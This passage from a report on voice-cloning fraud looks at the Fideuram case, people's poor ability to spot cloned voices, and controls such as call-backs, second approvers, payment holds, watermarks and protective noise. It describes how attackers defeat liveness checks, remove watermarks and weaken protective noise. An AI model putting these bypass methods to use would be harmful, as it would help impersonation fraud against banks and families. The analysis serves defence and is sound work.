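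Sensors worn on the body avoid the problem of distance. *Beyond the Voice* (2025) describes an earlier system, Jawthenticate, that places one sensor behind the ear and another near the jaw. From three seconds of speech, it reached a balanced accuracy of 97.07%, which is the average of the share of genuine users accepted and the share of impostors rejected. Few bank customers would wear such a device for a routine enquiry.

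Hao and colleagues' system, published in November 2026, needs only ordinary smartphones. The caller's phone emits tones of 20 kilohertz and above, measures how the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks reflect them, and hides a matching watermark in the outgoing speech. The other phone checks the watermark. Both people need the app and must call over the internet. The researchers recorded 22 people on eight phones and tested the system against several kinds of attack.

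| Fake speech sent with | Replayed recordings accepted | Synthetic speech accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No ultrasound | 1% | 1% |
| Unrelated ultrasound | 0% | 0% |
| Ultrasound from another person saying the same sentence in time | 37% | 30% |

The last row matters most, because an attacker who knows how the system works can mouth along. For live voice conversion, Hao and colleagues report the delay instead of how often the system accepts the converted voice. They regard this delay as a serious obstacle. However, the fastest converter took only 36 milliseconds, while their own system can add a delay of nearly 200 milliseconds.

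OriginStory, an Arizona State University project, was one of the winners of the US Federal Trade Commission's voice-cloning challenge. The FTC's *The Challenge* describes a plan to use sensors already built into many devices to record speech together with signals from the throat and mouth, then mark the audio as human as it is recorded. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers develop special microphone to verify human speech* (2024) adds that software could show the mark to listeners. The university's later *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI* still presents OriginStory as a university research project. It appears to have no published error rate and no product on sale, so a bank can't yet plan to use it.

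### What an ordinary phone call carries

Most of this evidence never reaches a bank that answers ordinary phone calls.

| Evidence | Does it survive an ordinary call? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | Yes | Software that checks the words |
| Whispering, cupped hand, foreign words | Probably, with some loss | A test on real phone audio |
| Bursts of breath, around 100 hertz | No, a traditional line cuts off below about 300 hertz | An app that records the full sound |
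| Ultrasound, around 20,000 hertz | No | An app that emits and measures it |
| Throat radar or jaw sensors | No, they don't measure sound | A device that sends the readings |

The PITCH results don't settle how well spoken challenges work over a traditional phone line, because participants recorded themselves through a website and the analysed sound had about twice the frequency range of such a line. The researchers also left the music challenges out of their smartphone tests, because the caller would need a second device to play the music.

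The physical cues therefore need an app or device that the bank trusts. But if the customer has a registered app, the bank can already use it to approve the request with a key stored on the phone. This possession factor doesn't depend on how the caller sounds. A liveness cue then mainly helps when someone else has the unlocked phone.

*MagLive* (2024) uses a phone's built-in magnetometer, the sensor behind the compass, to distinguish a loudspeaker from a person. This works only at close range because magnetic signals fade quickly with distance. The system therefore first has to check that the source of the sound is close to the phone.

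### Injection attacks and trusted sensors

A magnetometer that checks for a loudspeaker can't detect an injection attack, which bypasses the microphone and needs no loudspeaker. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* notes that an attacker can feed a swapped face into a video call through software that imitates a camera, without breaking into any server. Software can imitate a microphone in the same way.

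The bank therefore needs evidence about the sensor as well as the speaker. Temoshok and colleagues, whose rules allow other biometrics but not voice, recommend that the checking system establish the sensor's integrity. It can authenticate a known sensor, rely on tests against performance standards, or read an attestation, which is a signed statement from the device about its hardware and software.

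The rules are stricter when a central server makes the comparison, as in a bank's voiceprint system. The server must authenticate the sensor or device before a sample is captured, and the sample must travel over an authenticated, protected channel. An ordinary phone call meets neither requirement, but a banking app can meet both.

Authentication protects the sample only after the sensor has captured it. Han and colleagues point out that a compromised recorder can accept forged audio and still give it a valid signature. They assume that nobody has tampered with their radar. They didn't run injection attacks because they reasoned that forged audio would arrive without matching throat movement.

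Buyers can now ask for an outside assessment. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the 2025 rules into criteria that assessors can check, including some for detecting injection attacks. Certificates under the previous rules remain valid until a supplier's next three-yearly assessment, so buyers should ask which version a certificate covers.

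### How to read a liveness test

Temoshok and colleagues recommend that a biometric system let through fewer than 7% of presentation attacks in testing. In a presentation attack, someone presents a fake to the real sensor, for example by playing a recording into a microphone. The recommendation does not apply to voice, but it is a useful benchmark for checks that a live person is speaking.

A small test can't support such a claim. If the true success rate were 7%, the chance of *n* independent attacks all failing would be 0.93ⁿ. That falls below 5% when

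$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.93} \approx 41.3$$

so a vendor needs 42 attacks with none accepted to support the claim at 95% confidence. If the system accepts one attack, the vendor needs 66, and if it accepts two, 88. As in a test of the bypass rate, the attacks should imitate many different people.

The result also covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. Forty-two failed replays don't show how the system would handle live voice conversion, and a test with loudspeakers does not cover injection. Hao and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of attacks matters. Across all six of their combinations, the system accepted about 12% of attacks. Without the two in which the ultrasound matched the sentence, the average would have been 0.5%, well below the 7% limit.

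Seven per cent is also a high limit if attackers can retry. Under the same rules, a system whose attack detection meets the requirements can allow up to ten consecutive failures before it must impose a delay. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would get through at least once about 52% of the time. The rules reduce this risk by accepting a biometric only with a physical device, such as a registered phone or security key. A bank that uses a liveness check without a second factor should set a much lower limit.

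Vendors should also report how many genuine callers failed in the same test, at the same settings.

### What the checks cost callers

Callers in the PITCH study took about six seconds to complete a challenge, but an agent also has to explain the task and perhaps repeat it. If each challenge took 30 seconds in total, challenging every caller would add more than 800 hours to 100,000 calls. Challenging only 2,000 risky requests would add about 17 hours. If the machine's 12.3% error rate applied equally to genuine and cloned speech, about 245 of those customers would fail and need another check.

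Requiring callers to pass several challenges stops more clones but also rejects more genuine callers. Suppose a clone passes a challenge 20% of the time and a genuine caller passes 90% of the time. If the results are independent and the caller must pass two challenges, 4% of clones get through and 19% of genuine callers fail.

Some customers can't do what the bank asks. A person who stammers may not start speaking within one second, and someone with a damaged larynx may be unable to raise their pitch. Mittal and colleagues say they have not tested speech impairments, and suggest adjusting the thresholds for people known to have them. Even among their paid participants, human checkers judged that only 43% of attempts to speak while holding the nose followed the instruction. Temoshok and colleagues require an alternative that uses no biometrics. A bank should offer one before a customer fails,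 without asking for a medical explanation.

Noise causes a similar problem. The software may not detect a customer's whisper on a train, and the customer may not want to sing in front of other passengers. Agents should be able to switch to a call-back instead.

Challenges go out of date. Mittal and colleagues found that six of the nine challenges *Deepfake CAPTCHA* had tested against an older voice converter were ineffective against the newer FreeVC. They expect some challenge will always defeat cloning systems, because these systems don't simulate the physics of human speech. That argument is weak, since a model can learn to imitate a sound from examples without simulating how a body makes it. Mittal and colleagues themselves attribute FreeVC's trouble with high-pitched speech to a shortage of high-pitched recordings in its training data, which a developer could fix.

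The tests did not cover commercial cloning services either, and the results are now about two years old. A bank that uses challenges should test each one against current generators before introducing it, repeat this every few months, and have a replacement ready for any challenge that clones begin to pass.

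## Protecting checks that rely on a human listener

In February 2026 fraudsters used a text message, a phone call in a familiar voice and some emails to persuade the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, to send about €95 million to foreign accounts. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the fraud in September, and Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gives the fullest account in English.

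The chairman, Paolo Molesini, first received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender and the owner of Fideuram. The sender wanted urgent transfers for an overseas deal. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that the sender alluded to technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly, and that a sum of nearly €100 million was normal for such a deal.

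A caller posing as a senior partner at an international law firm then confirmed the request. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm supplied the account details. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the finance director made the transfers on the chairman's instructions. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the money left within a few hours.

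Reuters' sources say that authorities recovered roughly €53 million and that about €36 million is missing. Together, those sums are €6 million short of the total. Il Giornale reports that "at least" €36 million is missing, which may account for the gap, but nobody has explained it publicly.

Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and the Italian outlets mostly retell Corriere della Sera's story. None of them explains how anyone established that the lawyer's voice was synthetic. For someone designing controls, whether it was synthetic matters less than the order of events, because a good human mimic could have exploited the same gaps.

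### Where the transfers could have stopped

| What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The chairman received an urgent message in the chief executive's name | Ringing the chief executive on a number already on file |
| A caller with the lawyer's voice confirmed the deal | Ringing the lawyer through his firm's switchboard |
| Emails supplied the accounts to pay | Checking the accounts with Intesa's own treasury |
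| The chairman told the finance director to pay | A second approver who got the request from Intesa, separately from the chairman |
| The money left within hours | A hold on first payments to new payees |

Either of the first two calls would probably have ended the fraud, because the chief executive had sent no message and the real lawyer knew nothing about the deal. Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had gone.

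The lawyer's call seemed to come from a second, independent source, although the same people had arranged both the message and the call. Suppose that a share *h* of genuine requests and a share *f* of fraudulent ones come with a confirming call. Receiving such a call changes the odds that the request is genuine:

$$\text{odds after the call} = \text{odds before the call} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

A fraudster can make a confirming call with every false request. If fraudsters always do this, receiving a call can't make a request more likely to be genuine, and if only half of genuine requests come with a call, receiving one halves the odds that the request is genuine. With a call-back, however, the recipient decides whom to ring, and the real person will normally deny a false request.

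In the 2024 fraud on the engineering firm Arup, an employee in Hong Kong also accepted a confirmation that the attackers had arranged. Il Post, which describes the victim only as a financial institution, says that a message about a confidential transaction made the employee suspicious. The attackers then invited him to a video meeting in which a deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed the request, and the company lost $25 million. The employee either had no reliable way to check the request or didn't use one.

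In 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of an Italian minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, according to Reuters. Il Giornale reported that the impostor asked for the money to free two fictitious hostages in the Middle East. A hostage negotiation is a useful pretext because it explains both the urgency and the secrecy. Moratti later got almost all of the money back.

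Frauds on families are harder to document, because people rarely record the call and can't show afterwards that the voice was a clone. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged such calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice, apparently from the first person's number. The combination was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work especially well with a fake family emergency, such as an arrest or a car accident. Seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the experiment tested a familiar voice together with a familiar number, which most listening tests don't do.

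### How well people recognise a clone

The listening experiment mentioned at the start of this report is from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024). The researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from each person's answers to two prompts. In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were synthetic.

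| Pair of clips | Median share judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% |
| Two different speakers with similar voices | 11.1% |

These figures show why recognising a voice used to be a reasonable check. If the only possible impostor is someone who happens to sound similar, a match multiplies the odds that the speaker is genuine by about nine (100 divided by 11.1). If the impostor is using a clone, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Both numbers are rough, because they compare medians and the listeners were judging strangers' voices from clips that averaged about five seconds.

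In the second test, another 300 people judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones.

Müller and Choong (2026) describe the largest experiment, an online game, in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on speech from 138 synthesis systems. Accuracy on fakes was 71.2%, close to the 72.9% in a similar 2021 game, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, with an accuracy of 61.3%.

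Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real recordings. Part of the fall in accuracy may have another cause, because two of the three collections that supplied the real speech appeared after the 2021 study. An employee with these error rates would wrongly suspect about 360 of every 1,000 genuine callers.

Listeners did even worse in two smaller studies. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 people classified 40 human voices and 40 clones. They judged the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices human 62% of the time, according to Notebookcheck. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from both sets, which may have made the real voices sound less human.

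*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell synthetic voices from human ones reading scripts based on real scams, such as a call about bank fraud. They were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and were often confident when wrong. The study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, which were stock commercial voices rather than clones, so the result may reflect those four voices more than listeners' ability in general.

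| Study | Listeners | Fakes judged correctly | Real voices judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | 37.5% for both together | |

Inattention doesn't seem to be the main problem. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally lower their accuracy. But a memory task is very different from a director demanding a payment before the markets close, so the result can't show how people cope with that kind of pressure.

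### Does it help to know the speaker?

A clerk who has worked with a director for years knows his voice much better than a stranger who has heard one short clip. The evidence is mixed on whether this familiarity helps people detect a cloned voice.

López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned interview clips of Spanish celebrities to 28 people. Accuracy was 76.7% when listeners knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper also cites a survey of 200 people that found a much larger gap, with about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. Yet Gohsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

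In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of a social media creator whom the participants followed. In written comments, participants often recognised the creator but also mentioned differences from the original voice. The study did not test detection, and the character's stiff face may have made participants more critical. Still, the comments suggest that people who know a voice well can sometimes hear that something is wrong with a clone.

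An employee who thinks a colleague sounds odd has good reason to stop and check. A voice that sounds normal is little evidence that the caller is genuine, so the employee should still follow the same procedure as for a stranger. Molesini, for example, was convinced by the voice even though he knew the lawyer personally.

### Training and warnings

Short training only slightly improves people's ability to tell fake speech from real speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after they heard 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". After the training, their brain responses to the two kinds of speech differed more, but they were only minimally better at telling them apart. Sun and colleagues describe a larger experiment in English and Mandarin in which hearing examples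 of fakes beforehand also helped only slightly.

Practice with immediate feedback may work a little better. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67% in people's first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, with no further gain after about 20. Some of this improvement may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50.

People often rely on cues that don't help them recognise a synthetic voice. In Bhatti and colleagues' study, listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the synthetic clips contained these too. In Barrington and colleagues' tests, listeners mentioned background noise 79 times, but it made no significant difference to accuracy.

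Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, because longer and less scripted speech was easier to judge in their study. This is easy to try but has two weaknesses. The study's clones were made with text-to-speech software, whereas an attacker using live voice conversion can answer spontaneously, with his own hesitations. Listeners were also more likely to judge that two clips came from the same person when the clips were longer, so a long conversation could make a good clone more convincing.

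Warning employees about voice clones may make them doubt genuine callers too, without making them better at telling the two apart. Even people who express suspicion often comply with scam callers, according to research cited by Bhatti and colleagues, and the employee at Arup did the same. Training time is therefore better spent rehearsing what to do when a call seems suspicious, including how to tell a senior manager that a payment will have to wait.

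The evidence for the procedures below comes mainly from how known frauds unfolded and how each control works. Trials comparing organisations with and without these procedures would be stronger evidence.

### Calling back

In a call-back, the employee ends the contact and calls a number that was on file before the request arrived, never one taken from the message, the email signature or the caller. Once the right person answers, the employee should ask what payment that person requested, how much and to whom, before reading out any details. Otherwise, a busy person may say "yes, fine" to a question they only half heard.

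A familiar number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling, because callers can fake it. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports ten phone-scam experiments on 3,000 people at a university who had no warning. A faked caller ID significantly increased how many people gave away their Social Security numbers. Calling back on the real number is safer, because faking that number on an incoming call doesn't divert outgoing calls to it.

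A call to confirm a payment takes only a few minutes, but reaching the executive can take much longer, because they may be on a plane or asleep in another time zone. Each executive should have a deputy who knows about their payments and can confirm them.

Fraudsters who pose as a superior can discourage a call-back by saying that they are in a meeting and must not be called, or that the deal is so confidential that a call would be a breach. A junior employee who calls anyway risks annoying the real director. Directors should remove that risk in advance by signing a rule that an unanswered call-back means no payment, whoever asks, so that an employee who refuses to pay is following the directors' own instructions.

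Call-backs can also fail if the attacker has changed the number on file or taken over the real one, for example by persuading a phone company to move it to a new SIM card. A company can reduce the first risk by calling the old number for a few weeks after any change. For very large payments, it can confirm the request through a second route, such as the switchboard or a colleague sitting near the supposed caller.

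### A second approver

At Fideuram, at least two people handled the payment, but the finance director acted on the word of a chairman whom the fraudsters had already deceived. A second approver adds protection only if they have their own evidence that the request is genuine.

Suppose two approvers would each spot a fraudulent request 60% of the time. If they judge independently, 16% of fraudulent requests will get past both, compared with 40% if the second trusts the first. Their judgments also won't be independent if both listen to the same caller, because a clone that convinces one will often convince the other.

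The second approver should receive the original request through the payment system and verify it with a different person. The supposed deal belonged to Intesa, so someone in Intesa's treasury could have said whether it existed. A second approval takes more staff time than a call-back and requires cover for holidays, so most organisations will want to set an amount below which one approval is enough. They should apply that threshold to the combined payments to each payee, or a fraudster can split a large sum into several small ones.

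Requiring a second approval is weakest when the second approver reports to the first. A finance director who blocks a chairman's urgent payment is questioning the chairman's judgment, and may cost the bank a great deal of money if the deal is real. It is safer to require approval from someone outside that reporting line, and to have the software block the payment without it. The chairman must not be able to waive the rule. In this case the fraudster deceived the boss himself, whereas fraud procedures often assume that the fraudster will impersonate the boss to a junior employee.

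### Holding payments to new payees

Delaying a transfer gives the other controls time to work. Fideuram detected the irregular transfers quickly, according to Reuters, but still had to chase the money through several countries. Il Giornale reports that a bank in China blocked and returned more than €40 million, and that prosecutors traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. The fraudsters had converted the missing €36 million into cryptocurrency. If Fideuram had held the transfers for a day, it might have detected them before any money left.

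Delaying most payments costs very little. At an interest rate of 3% a year, holding €95 million for one day costs about €7,800, so the missing €36 million would pay for more than 4,600 such delays. The cost is much higher when a contract has a fixed deadline, as in a company acquisition. But the parties to a genuine deal usually know the deadline in advance and can register the payee days earlier.

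Someone also needs to check the payee during the 24-hour hold, or the money will just leave a day later. The hold should cover new payees and changes to an existing supplier's bank details. It should also cover the first large payment to any payee, because a fraudster can send a small invoice first and wait before requesting a larger sum.

Fraudsters invent urgency to get past payment holds. The message to Molesini described an opportunity that Intesa would miss without immediate transfers. Companies need a way to release a payment early, but a senior person's request alone should not be enough, because a fraudster with a clone of that person's voice could make the same request. Early release should require more evidence than the normal route, such as a call-back plus an approver from another department.

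### Code words

Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence except for families and friends to agree on a code word. They gave this opinion after the calls, and the study didn't test whether code words work. The reasoning is sound, though, because cloning software copies a person's voice and can't supply a word the attacker doesn't know.

A code word costs nothing and suits a family or a small team. The person receiving the call should ask for it and give no hints. Members should agree on the word face to face, because an attacker with access to someone's messages could find it there. They should replace it after anyone says it to a caller who might have been an impostor.

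Code words are hard to manage in larger groups. Twenty executives would need 190 words for each pair to have its own. If all 20 share one word, one careless person can reveal it to an attacker. An attacker can also ring the real director, pose as an assistant who needs to "check the code", and then use the word in a second call.

Callers under real stress forget code words, and impostors pretend to have forgotten them. A caller claiming to be a daughter may sob that she can't think, and one claiming to be a chief executive may accuse an employee of playing games with him. Families and companies should decide beforehand that they will always call back if a caller doesn't give the code word. The person taking the call then doesn't have to choose between obeying the caller and accusing them of lying.

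### Help-desk resets

An attacker who gets a help desk to reset an executive's password may not need to fool anyone in finance. He could send a payment request from the executive's real account, approve it there, or change the phone number that colleagues use for call-backs. A help desk that resets passwords because the caller's voice sounds familiar can therefore undo the other controls.

The agent should be able to open a reset request but not complete it alone. The employee can complete it with a registered device or security key, or by showing identification in person. If the employee has lost every device, a manager needs to confirm the request, and the agent should call that manager on the number in the staff directory. The agent should follow these steps even when a synthetic-speech detector raises no alarm.

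The main burden falls on people who lose their phones. If 2% of a company's 5,000 employees did so each year, and each lost four hours of work before regaining access, the company would lose 400 hours a year. Giving employees a second security key to keep at home would avoid much of this.

Help-desk agents are often junior, and managers may judge them on how quickly they close calls. An executive who can't log in ten minutes before a board meeting will be hard to refuse, and so will an attacker using a clone of that executive's voice. Under that pressure, an agent may break a written rule. Software that gives the agent no way to override the check is safer, because he can then truthfully say that he can't. The executives most likely to demand an exception should be the first to receive spare keys.

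## Making voices harder to clone

The defences described so far begin when someone calls or sends a request, but other measures act earlier. Cloning companies can refuse to copy a voice without the speaker's consent and can watermark the speech they generate. Speakers can alter their recordings so that cloning works badly. A bank controls almost none of this, but it needs to judge how many clones these measures will stop and what it can infer about a call from the presence or absence of a watermark.

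### Consent checks

The least strict cloning services only require a customer to upload a recording and tick a box confirming that they have the right to clone the voice. This lets the company blame the customer if they lied, but it doesn't show that the speaker agreed, and it won't stop someone who plans to defraud a bank.

A stricter service requires a new recording of the speaker reading a consent statement aloud, and compares that voice with the one in the uploaded speech. An attacker who has only a podcast or a voicemail greeting lacks that recording, because the target never read the statement.

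In March 2025, the US non-profit Consumer Reports tested voice cloning products from six companies. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), these four asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two did more, and one required a spoken consent statement, but neither was foolproof. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the researchers used publicly available audio to clone voices with the four weaker products.

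An attacker who tried the six companies in any order would reach one of those four by the third attempt. Some of the companies may have tightened their checks since the test 21 months ago, but an attacker needs only one that hasn't. Consumer Reports also argued that products with minimal safeguards may break existing consumer protection law, in which case regulators could act without new legislation.

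Microsoft has stricter rules for custom voices. According to Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project*, the speaker must record a statement that gives their name, names the company that will use the voice, and acknowledges that the company will create a synthetic version of it. Microsoft then checks that the same person is speaking in the training recordings. Because the statement names the company, another company can't reuse it.

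Microsoft also decides who may use the service. At launch, it reviewed each proposed use and made customers agree to a code of conduct, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Custom Neural Voice in limited access*. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice to users of its call-centre software, still lists the speaker's explicit consent and Microsoft's approval as conditions.

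Approval can take time. In *Custom Avatar*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Amrutha M (2026) describes applying for a related feature and hearing nothing back. A bank that wants to clone volunteers' voices for its own tests should allow for such delays.

Comparing the consent statement with the training recordings is itself speaker verification, which clones can fool. A cloning company that relies on this comparison therefore needs to measure the comparison's bypass rate, as a bank does for its own voice checks.

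More seriously, attackers don't need a cloning company. Hong and colleagues made their clones with freely available systems, and nobody checks for consent when an attacker runs such software on his own computer. Consent checks are most likely to stop people with little technical skill, such as a coworker with a grudge. They may also help the police afterwards, because a commercial service may hold the customer's payment details and the recording he uploaded.

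### Watermarks in generated speech

An audio watermark is a signal that software adds to speech, too faint for listeners to notice but readable by a matching detector. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe how most schemes work. The embedding software takes a clip and a message *w*, which is a string of ones and zeros, and hides the message in the sound. Later, the detector reads a string *w′* from whatever clip it receives and measures how well the two match:

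$$A=\frac{\text{bits of } w' \text{ that match } w}{\text{all bits in } w}$$

A clip without a watermark scores about 0.5, because random guessing gets half the bits right. The detector reports a watermark if *A* is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the message has 16 bits and the bits read from unmarked speech are random.

| Matching bits required | Unmarked clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 3.8% |
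| 14 of 16 | 0.2% |
| 16 of 16 | 0.0015% |

At the strictest threshold, the detector raises almost no false alarms but misses any watermark in which the phone call has damaged a single bit.

Watermarks in speech are likely to be damaged. Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of removal, and none withstood them all. Some of the tests resemble what happens to speech in an ordinary call, when nobody is trying to remove the watermark. A filter that cuts high frequencies, as a traditional phone line does, lowered the accuracy of many schemes to below 0.6, although four stayed above 0.8. When the researchers played marked speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it again, all but two schemes fell to about the level of guessing. This test used only five clips per scheme, so the ranking of schemes is uncertain, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

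*P2Mark* (2025) tested three watermarking schemes with a similar filter and reports poor results for all of them. One of the three, AudioSeal, was among the four that held up in Wen and colleagues' test. The results may differ because the two studies used different filter settings. A bank would have to test any watermark on its own phone lines.

*The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) found that noise-removal software can also remove watermarks. Phones and meeting apps often clean up speech automatically, so a watermark might disappear without the attacker doing anything. The same paper cites attacks that replace a genuine watermark with a forged one, so even a readable mark doesn't prove which company's system generated the speech.

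A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a caller is genuine, because someone who runs an open cloning system can usually leave out the step that adds the mark. *P2Mark* builds the watermark into the model's parameters to prevent this, but that depends on developers choosing to do so. Guidelines on the EU's AI Act from the European Commission (2026) require complete open-source systems to mark their output, but only encourage marking by those who release a model on its own.

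If a share *m* of clones reach the bank with a readable watermark, and genuine callers have none, then finding no watermark multiplies the odds that the call is a clone by 1 − *m*. Suppose that half of attackers use services that add watermarks and that 60% of the marks survive the call. Then *m* is 0.3, and if 10 calls in 100,000 use clones, seven of those 10 will have no readable mark. A bank that relaxed its other checks whenever it found no watermark would also relax them for those seven calls.

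Finding a watermark is more useful, and should trigger the same kind of extra check as an alarm from a synthetic-speech detector. But at the 14-bit threshold, the bank would get about 210 false alarms per 100,000 calls and catch at most three clones. Raising the threshold to 16 bits would reduce the false alarms to one or two, but would probably also catch fewer clones.

The bank may also need a separate detector for each company's watermark, and each one would add false alarms. The European Commission says companies must make a means of detection available and should use a shared industry standard. Until such a standard exists, companies may use their own tools if these work with other companies' tools.

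Speakers can also watermark their own recordings, hoping that any clone will carry the mark. Wen and colleagues found that no watermark survived when a cloning system used the marked recording only as a sample of the voice. One scheme's watermark survived when they trained the system on marked speech, but attackers have little need for such training, since a few seconds of speech are now enough for a convincing clone.

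### Protective noise

Protective noise is meant to make the clone fail, so that there is nothing to trace. Before publishing a recording *x*, the speaker uses software to add a faint signal δ:

$$x' = x + \delta$$

The software keeps δ small enough that people hear little or no difference, and shapes it to disturb the numerical representation that a cloning system extracts from the voice. If this works, the cloning system still produces speech, but listeners would not mistake the voice for the speaker's and speaker verification would reject it.

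The best-known example is AntiFake, published in 2023. Its designers calculated the noise using several cloning systems at once, so that it would also work against systems they hadn't seen. *TTS-Guard* (2026) puts AntiFake's protection rate at 97%, falling to 41% when somebody tries to remove the noise.

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how well the protection holds up. The researchers started with 739 clones of 25 speakers, each of which passed at least one of two speaker-verification systems. They then repeated the cloning with protected recordings, and again after processing those recordings to weaken the protective noise. The ranges below show the results from the two systems.

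| Protection | Clones accepted with the noise intact | Clones accepted after weakening the noise |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 72–83% |

AntiFake looks weakest in the middle column partly because it faced a harder test. Against four cloning systems that the researchers used to calculate the noise, 0% to 6% of clones passed. Against two other systems, 33% to 46% passed, even though nobody had tried to weaken the noise. The results for these two systems are the better guide to real use, because a speaker can't know which cloning system an attacker will choose.

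The researchers also recalculated the noise with full knowledge of how an attacker would weaken it. In that test, which covered one protection method and one cloning system, one of the verification systems still accepted more than 80% of the clones. Speakers are at a further disadvantage because they have to choose the noise before they publish, and an attacker can keep the recording until someone develops a better way to remove the noise.

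Newer methods still trade protection against sound quality. The noise in *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) sounds considerably better than AntiFake's, but AntiFake prevented more clones in a test on a commercial cloning service. Common clean-up methods weakened the newer noise but didn't reliably remove it. This is encouraging, but Fan and colleagues got their much higher acceptance rates with a method designed specifically to defeat protective noise.

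Even if nobody could remove the noise, most people would still be exposed, because it protects only the copies they add it to. An executive who starts adding noise today can't protect last year's results call, which other people have already downloaded. A customer can't add it to voice messages that a relative has saved, or to answers recorded by a fake survey caller. As with deletion, protecting most of a person's recordings still leaves an attacker enough audio to clone the voice.

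Protective noise may still be worthwhile for someone who has few public recordings and is about to publish more, as long as the sound quality is acceptable. A bank should not treat a customer's voice as safer because the customer uses protective noise.

### What the law can reach

In February 2024, a few weeks after robocalls imitated President Biden, the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, ruled that existing limits on calls using an "artificial" voice also cover AI-generated voices. Businesses and campaigns generally need people's consent before calling them with such a voice. The ruling gives the authorities grounds to penalise mass callers they can identify, but it does little to stop a fraudster who phones a bank, because the limits mainly protect people's home and mobile phones.

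The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply cloning systems and on some of the people who use them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, suppliers must mark generated audio in a form that software can read, and make it detectable. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. It also applies to suppliers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU.

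Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Such a fine gives an established company a good reason to comply, but is less of a threat to an anonymous developer with no assets in Europe.

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Google has signed it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

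People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, but personal use is exempt. The European Commission treats any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit as professional, so the duty may well apply to habitual fraudsters who clone voices. They have no reason to comply, since they already risk prison for fraud and a label would expose the deception.

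India's IT Rules regulate online intermediaries, such as social media platforms. Seth notes that amendments in 2026 strengthened the requirements for labelling and tracing synthetic content. These requirements may help when a cloned voice spreads in a public post, as in the Pikesville High School case, but a label on a platform doesn't help a clerk who hears the clone on the phone.

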